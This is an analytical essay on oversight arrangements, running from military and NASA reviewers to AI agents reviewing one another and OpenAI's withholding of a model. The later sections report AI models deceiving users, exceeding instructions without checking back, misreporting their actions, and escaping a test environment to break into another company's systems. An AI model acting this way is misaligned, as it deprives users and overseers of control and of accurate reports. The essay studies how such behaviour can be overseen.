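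Fama and Jensen's evidence is that large companies, big partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits all have some kind of board that can approve major decisions and dismiss managers. That fits the theory, but it doesn't measure how much worse these organisations would do without a board. Mutual fund investors can also protect themselves without judging the managers' proposals. Each can withdraw their money without persuading anyone else, which leaves the managers with less to manage.

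### An adviser that may not build

An approver who lacks knowledge can hire an expert, but the expert may have something to sell. The US Air Force faced this problem in 1954, when it hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the technical work of the firms building its first long-range missiles. It barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making missile hardware. In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with a manufacturer, Thompson Products, and other contractors objected that a competitor now owned the adviser that saw their designs and judged their work.

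A House committee recommended turning the business that advised the Air Force into a non-profit organisation. In 1960 the Air Force set up the Aerospace Corporation, which took over much of the advisory work and could not compete for hardware contracts. The original business was then free to compete for them. In its Deepwater programme, by contrast, the Coast Guard took advice on what to buy from two companies that then received nearly all the money.

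In the 1990s the Air Force gave contractors more responsibility for their own work and reduced government oversight. In less than nine months in 1998 and 1999, three Titan IV launches failed to put military satellites into the right orbits. In one of them, someone had misplaced a decimal point in the upper stage's software, and none of the checks caught it. A review led by the retired general Larry Welch called for clearer government responsibility and more independent checking. A long run of successful launches followed, but the Air Force was also replacing the Titan IV with newer rockets, so nobody knows how much the extra checking contributed.

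The arrangement is expensive, since Aerospace employs more than 4,000 people. The adviser no longer has an interest in selling hardware, but it still has one in selling more advice. The Air Force can also come to depend on Aerospace's judgement much as it would on a contractor's, particularly if it has too few engineers of its own to notice when the advice is bad.

### Engineers outside the programme

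NASA had plenty of expertise in 2003, but people with doubts could not get the agency to act on them. A piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme, which had to meet a budget and a launch schedule, could also waive its own technical requirements. It had more than 3,000 waivers in force for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The board recommended a separate engineering authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers.

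NASA set up an independent technical authority, and within about a year reorganised it to give engineering chiefs at its centres the power. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded their opposition to launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

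In 2006, NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled engineers who objected to a shuttle launch. The shuttle returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove he was right. The oversight arrangement still worked, because the person with formal authority understood the objections when he made the decision. Before the Columbia accident in 2003, engineers' worries had never reached top management with as much force.

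The accident record is too short to show whether the reform made the shuttle safer. NASA lost two shuttles in the shuttle program's first 113 flights and none in the next 22. Even if the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about two in three.

Independence can also gradually be lost. In 2017 GAO reported that some officials in NASA's new deep-space exploration programme held both technical authority and management duties. They could face the same conflict the Columbia board had wanted to remove.

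In 2024, NASA overruled its contractor Boeing on how to bring two astronauts home from the space station. Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule had failed on the way there, but Boeing maintained that the capsule could still bring them back. NASA's managers weren't convinced and sent it back empty. It landed safely, so Boeing may have been right. NASA could be cautious because it had a second supplier, SpaceX, whose capsule later carried the astronauts home.

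### Two engines for one fighter

A second supplier mainly counters lock-in, but it also lets the buyer compare the two. In the 1970s only Pratt & Whitney made the engine for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine stalled in flight and its parts wore out early. The Air Force thought the company was slow to fix it, so it paid General Electric to adapt another engine. In 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric 75% of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney 25%, and it kept dividing orders by competition after that.

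Pratt & Whitney responded with a more reliable engine and better warranties. GAO later cited an evaluation that put the savings over the first four years at about 30% of purchase costs and 21% of lifetime costs. These figures depend on both measured prices and an estimate of what a single supplier would have charged.

The F-35 was supposed to have two engines as well. GAO calculated in 2007 that competition would repay the extra investment if it saved roughly 10–12%, which seemed reasonable given the earlier contest. The Pentagon thought the savings too uncertain and tried to cancel the second engine, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. Congress kept paying for it until 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion. In 2023 the Air Force chose to upgrade Pratt & Whitney's F-35 engine instead of buying a new one from General Electric.

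Nobody can observe what a rival would have charged for F-35 engines, or whether Pratt & Whitney would have done better with competition. GAO found that the company was still delivering the engines behind schedule in 2024.

A buyer that keeps two suppliers has to pay for two development programmes and two sets of spare parts. It must also give the losing supplier enough work to stay in business, and a supplier that knows this has less reason to try hard. For small orders, the second supplier may cost more than it could save.

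### Keeping part of the work

An organisation that keeps doing some of the work itself, as Phoenix did with refuse collection, has staff who can judge how well contractors do the rest. The US Coast Guard had to rebuild such a staff after it took over management of its Deepwater acquisition programme from contractors.

English hospitals may have more of this capacity than their managers realise. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* describes a 2026 study by Andrew Sturdy and colleagues, the first national study of the health service's own consultancy teams. These teams work on strategy, data analysis and service redesign, in single trusts and at regional and national level. Many managers have never heard of them and buy advice that someone elsewhere in the service could have given. Earlier research by Sturdy and colleagues linked hospitals'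 use of outside consultants to inefficiency. The 120 trusts in that research spent an average of £1.2 million each per year on outside consultants.

The Bristol researchers believe that internal teams offer better value than many outside firms and leave skills in the organisation. This is plausible, but they give no figure for the savings. A fair comparison would need trusts with similar problems, some using internal teams and others hiring consultants. The teams have begun to form a network, which could make such a comparison easier.

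Keeping work in house can become a formality. American law generally limits contractors to half of each military service's spending on major repairs. A service can obey that rule even if its own mechanics lack the manuals for a particular repair, as happened with the F-35. In-house staff need to do enough difficult work to stay good at it.

### Moving people on

Staff who supervise the same contractor or client for years may start to see things from its side. Rotating staff counters this, and researchers have been able to measure the effects because employers can move people on a fixed schedule.

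Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank in Argentina that normally moved its loan officers to new clients after three years. As the move approached, the officers' reports on their clients became more accurate and contained more bad news. An officer who hides a client's troubles looks bad when a successor discovers them, so reporting them first is safer. The bank's lending also became more responsive to the reports. Klaus Abbink (2004) found in a laboratory game that bribes fell when officials and businesses met a new partner in every round instead of staying with the same one.

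Rotation also loses knowledge. The Coast Guard lost experience this way during Deepwater, while the contractors' staff could stay. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) found that when a new party narrowly won a Brazilian town's election, more school staff lost or changed their jobs, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05–0.08 standard deviations. Those changes were disorderly and political, so a planned rotation would probably do less harm.

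The bank that rotated its loan officers avoided much of the loss of knowledge that rotation can cause, because each officer's reports stayed on file for the next. Rotation works worst where the important knowledge isn't written down, and an experienced executor also has the largest advantage over a new supervisor there.

### Checking one AI model with another

Software makes some of these arrangements much cheaper. For a fraction of a clerk's wages, a company can have one AI agent propose an action and another approve it. The healthcare owner who couldn't read code did something similar, but the agents all came from a single family of models.

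Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its tasks, and a reviewing model misses 20% of mistakes in general. If the two err independently, 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% of its mistakes, 3% of tasks do. Adding a second reviewer that also misses 20% of mistakes would reduce the 1% to 0.2% if its errors were independent too. But if it misses 90% of what the first reviewer missed, it would reduce the 3% only to 2.7%.

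Using models from different makers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may differ, but makers still train on much of the same text.

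In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should delegate tasks, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that too little variety among executors makes them fail together. A buyer can partly address this by collecting mistakes its agent has made and choosing as reviewer the model that finds the most, regardless of which company made it.

The Aerospace Corporation suggests that the reviewer should also come from a firm that sells no agents, because a company that sells an agent has a reason to sell a check that rarely interrupts it. Somebody would still need to test whether the reviewer was any good.

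### Where people should decide

Human attention is scarce. A supervisor with two hours a day can give 30 seconds each to 240 requests or 20 minutes each to six. Claude Code's users already seem to take roughly the second approach, since they reject plans far more often than single commands. The healthcare owner also saved her attention for a few points, such as the release of each change.

Tomašev and colleagues propose choosing these points by how easily someone could undo the result. An agent can draft an email freely, but sending it, making a trade or deleting a database calls for stricter authority because these steps are irreversible. They also recommend handing over a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and splitting it into smaller pieces until each can be verified. For tasks below a certain level of importance, they accept that all this checking takes more effort than it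 is worth.

This would catch some problems that approval of each step would miss. In the customer list example, a person who had to approve only the upload would have had time to look at what was in the folder. But it wouldn't catch a policy that builds up through small choices. No single hospital order is important enough for the purchasing manager to review, even if thousands of orders together shut out small suppliers. She also needs to check a random sample of orders and look for patterns.

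Somebody has to prevent the approval points from changing unnoticed, as they did when the administrator raised the payments agent's limit to $5,000. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a World Economic Forum proposal to keep a single record of what each agent may do, under what conditions, and who oversees it. A department head could then see that the limit had changed. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question instructions that are permitted but ambiguous, as one of the twenty clerks might have done.

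There is very little evidence on whether these proposals work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but doesn't test it. The closest thing to a trial that Duet reports is an experiment by Andon Labs, a start-up that let AI agents manage a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco without human oversight. The agents hired staff and dealt with suppliers, but the café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its menu, and the shop's agent struggled to set prices that suited demand. An owner who had to approve large orders would probably have noticed the first problem, but this is a guess, because the experiment had no comparison café where an owner did so. A person might have missed the pricing mistakes too.

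### Practising without the agent

People can use those 20 minutes well only if they still understand the work. Airlines have faced this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their handling of the controls was mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

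This small study suggests that supervisors of AI agents should practise judgement more than routine execution. A programmer could spend a day a month, about 5% of her working time, diagnosing faults in unfamiliar code without help. She would probably learn less by spending that day typing out simple functions by hand.

Practice can also produce evidence about the agent. The purchasing manager could choose the supplier for 20 orders a month before seeing the agent's choices, then compare the two. She would keep her skills and learn how often the agent departs from what she wants. If she saw its choices first, she might talk herself into agreeing.

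Employers will be tempted to drop unaided practice because they pay for it every month and may never see the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making it a goal to preserve human skill when dividing tasks between people and agents. But no trial has yet shown how much practice someone needs to stay competent to supervise an agent.

### Rehearsing a replacement

An organisation that has a second supplier on paper may still be unable to switch. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to write and test exit plans for suppliers that support their critical functions. In June 2026, the US government's order left Anthropic's customers without the company's two best models, an unplanned test of whether they could switch.

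Suppose a bank will need an agent for two more years, and switching to another maker's model would cost £500,000. By the earlier formula, the bank would put up with as much as £250,000 a year in higher prices and unwanted choices before leaving. If it continuously runs a small part of its work on the rival model, at a cost of £60,000 a year, it finds most of the problems in advance. That cuts the switching cost to £200,000, and the most the bank would tolerate falls to £100,000 a year. Because the current supplier could still take that £100,000, running the rival model pays for itself only if the supplier would otherwise have cost the bank more than £160,000 a year, and a well-behaved supplier might have cost less than that.

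Tomašev and colleagues go further and want a principal to be able to change executors mid-task. They acknowledge that this wastes some of the work already done. Switching also requires records that the new model can use, so an organisation should keep its instructions and logs in a form that isn't tied to one model maker.

The Argentine bank's rotation of loan officers offers little guidance on replacing AI models on a schedule. The officers became more candid because they worried about what a successor would reveal, and nobody has shown that AI agents respond to the same incentive. Human supervisors would also have to learn each new model's typical mistakes. Rotating the supervisors may be more useful, since a newcomer is less used to approving whatever the agent suggests.

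### A developer that refused its own product

Customers can't inspect a model before its maker finishes it, so they depend on the maker to reject bad ones. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting what it had done.

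Decision authority drifts to an agent when it exceeds its instructions and makes decisions that belong to the user. An agent that misreports its actions makes it harder for the user to detect that drift.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, gave Astra the company's highest risk rating for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release, whereas it responded to unreliable behaviour with a refusal.

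OpenAI has since described its approval process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model starts in research, moves to use by OpenAI's own staff, and only then goes to customers. It has to pass a safety review before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release. It also limits what models can reach and monitors what they do.

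Staged reviews put human decisions at the points where a model's mistakes begin to affect more people. They were a response to a failure in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

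Such caution is expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and a cancelled launch means lost sales. OpenAI also hasn't yet met its own standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run, but describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

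OpenAI separates roles only partly. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders who approve a release are also responsible for the company's revenue, a conflict much like the one the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in the shuttle programme.

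Halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been good business, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them. A model that pleased its users while harming other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's oversight. The halt became a delay when OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, had welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem.

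One public refusal proves that OpenAI's reviewers can stop a product, but not how many models they approved that an independent reviewer would have stopped. Any approval rate has the same problem. Outsiders may soon know more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which, like rotation, address the danger of capture.

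Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. This matters because the US government has already shown that it can order a company to withdraw a model. To use that power well, it needs to hear about a model's faults from someone other than the company that wants to sell it.
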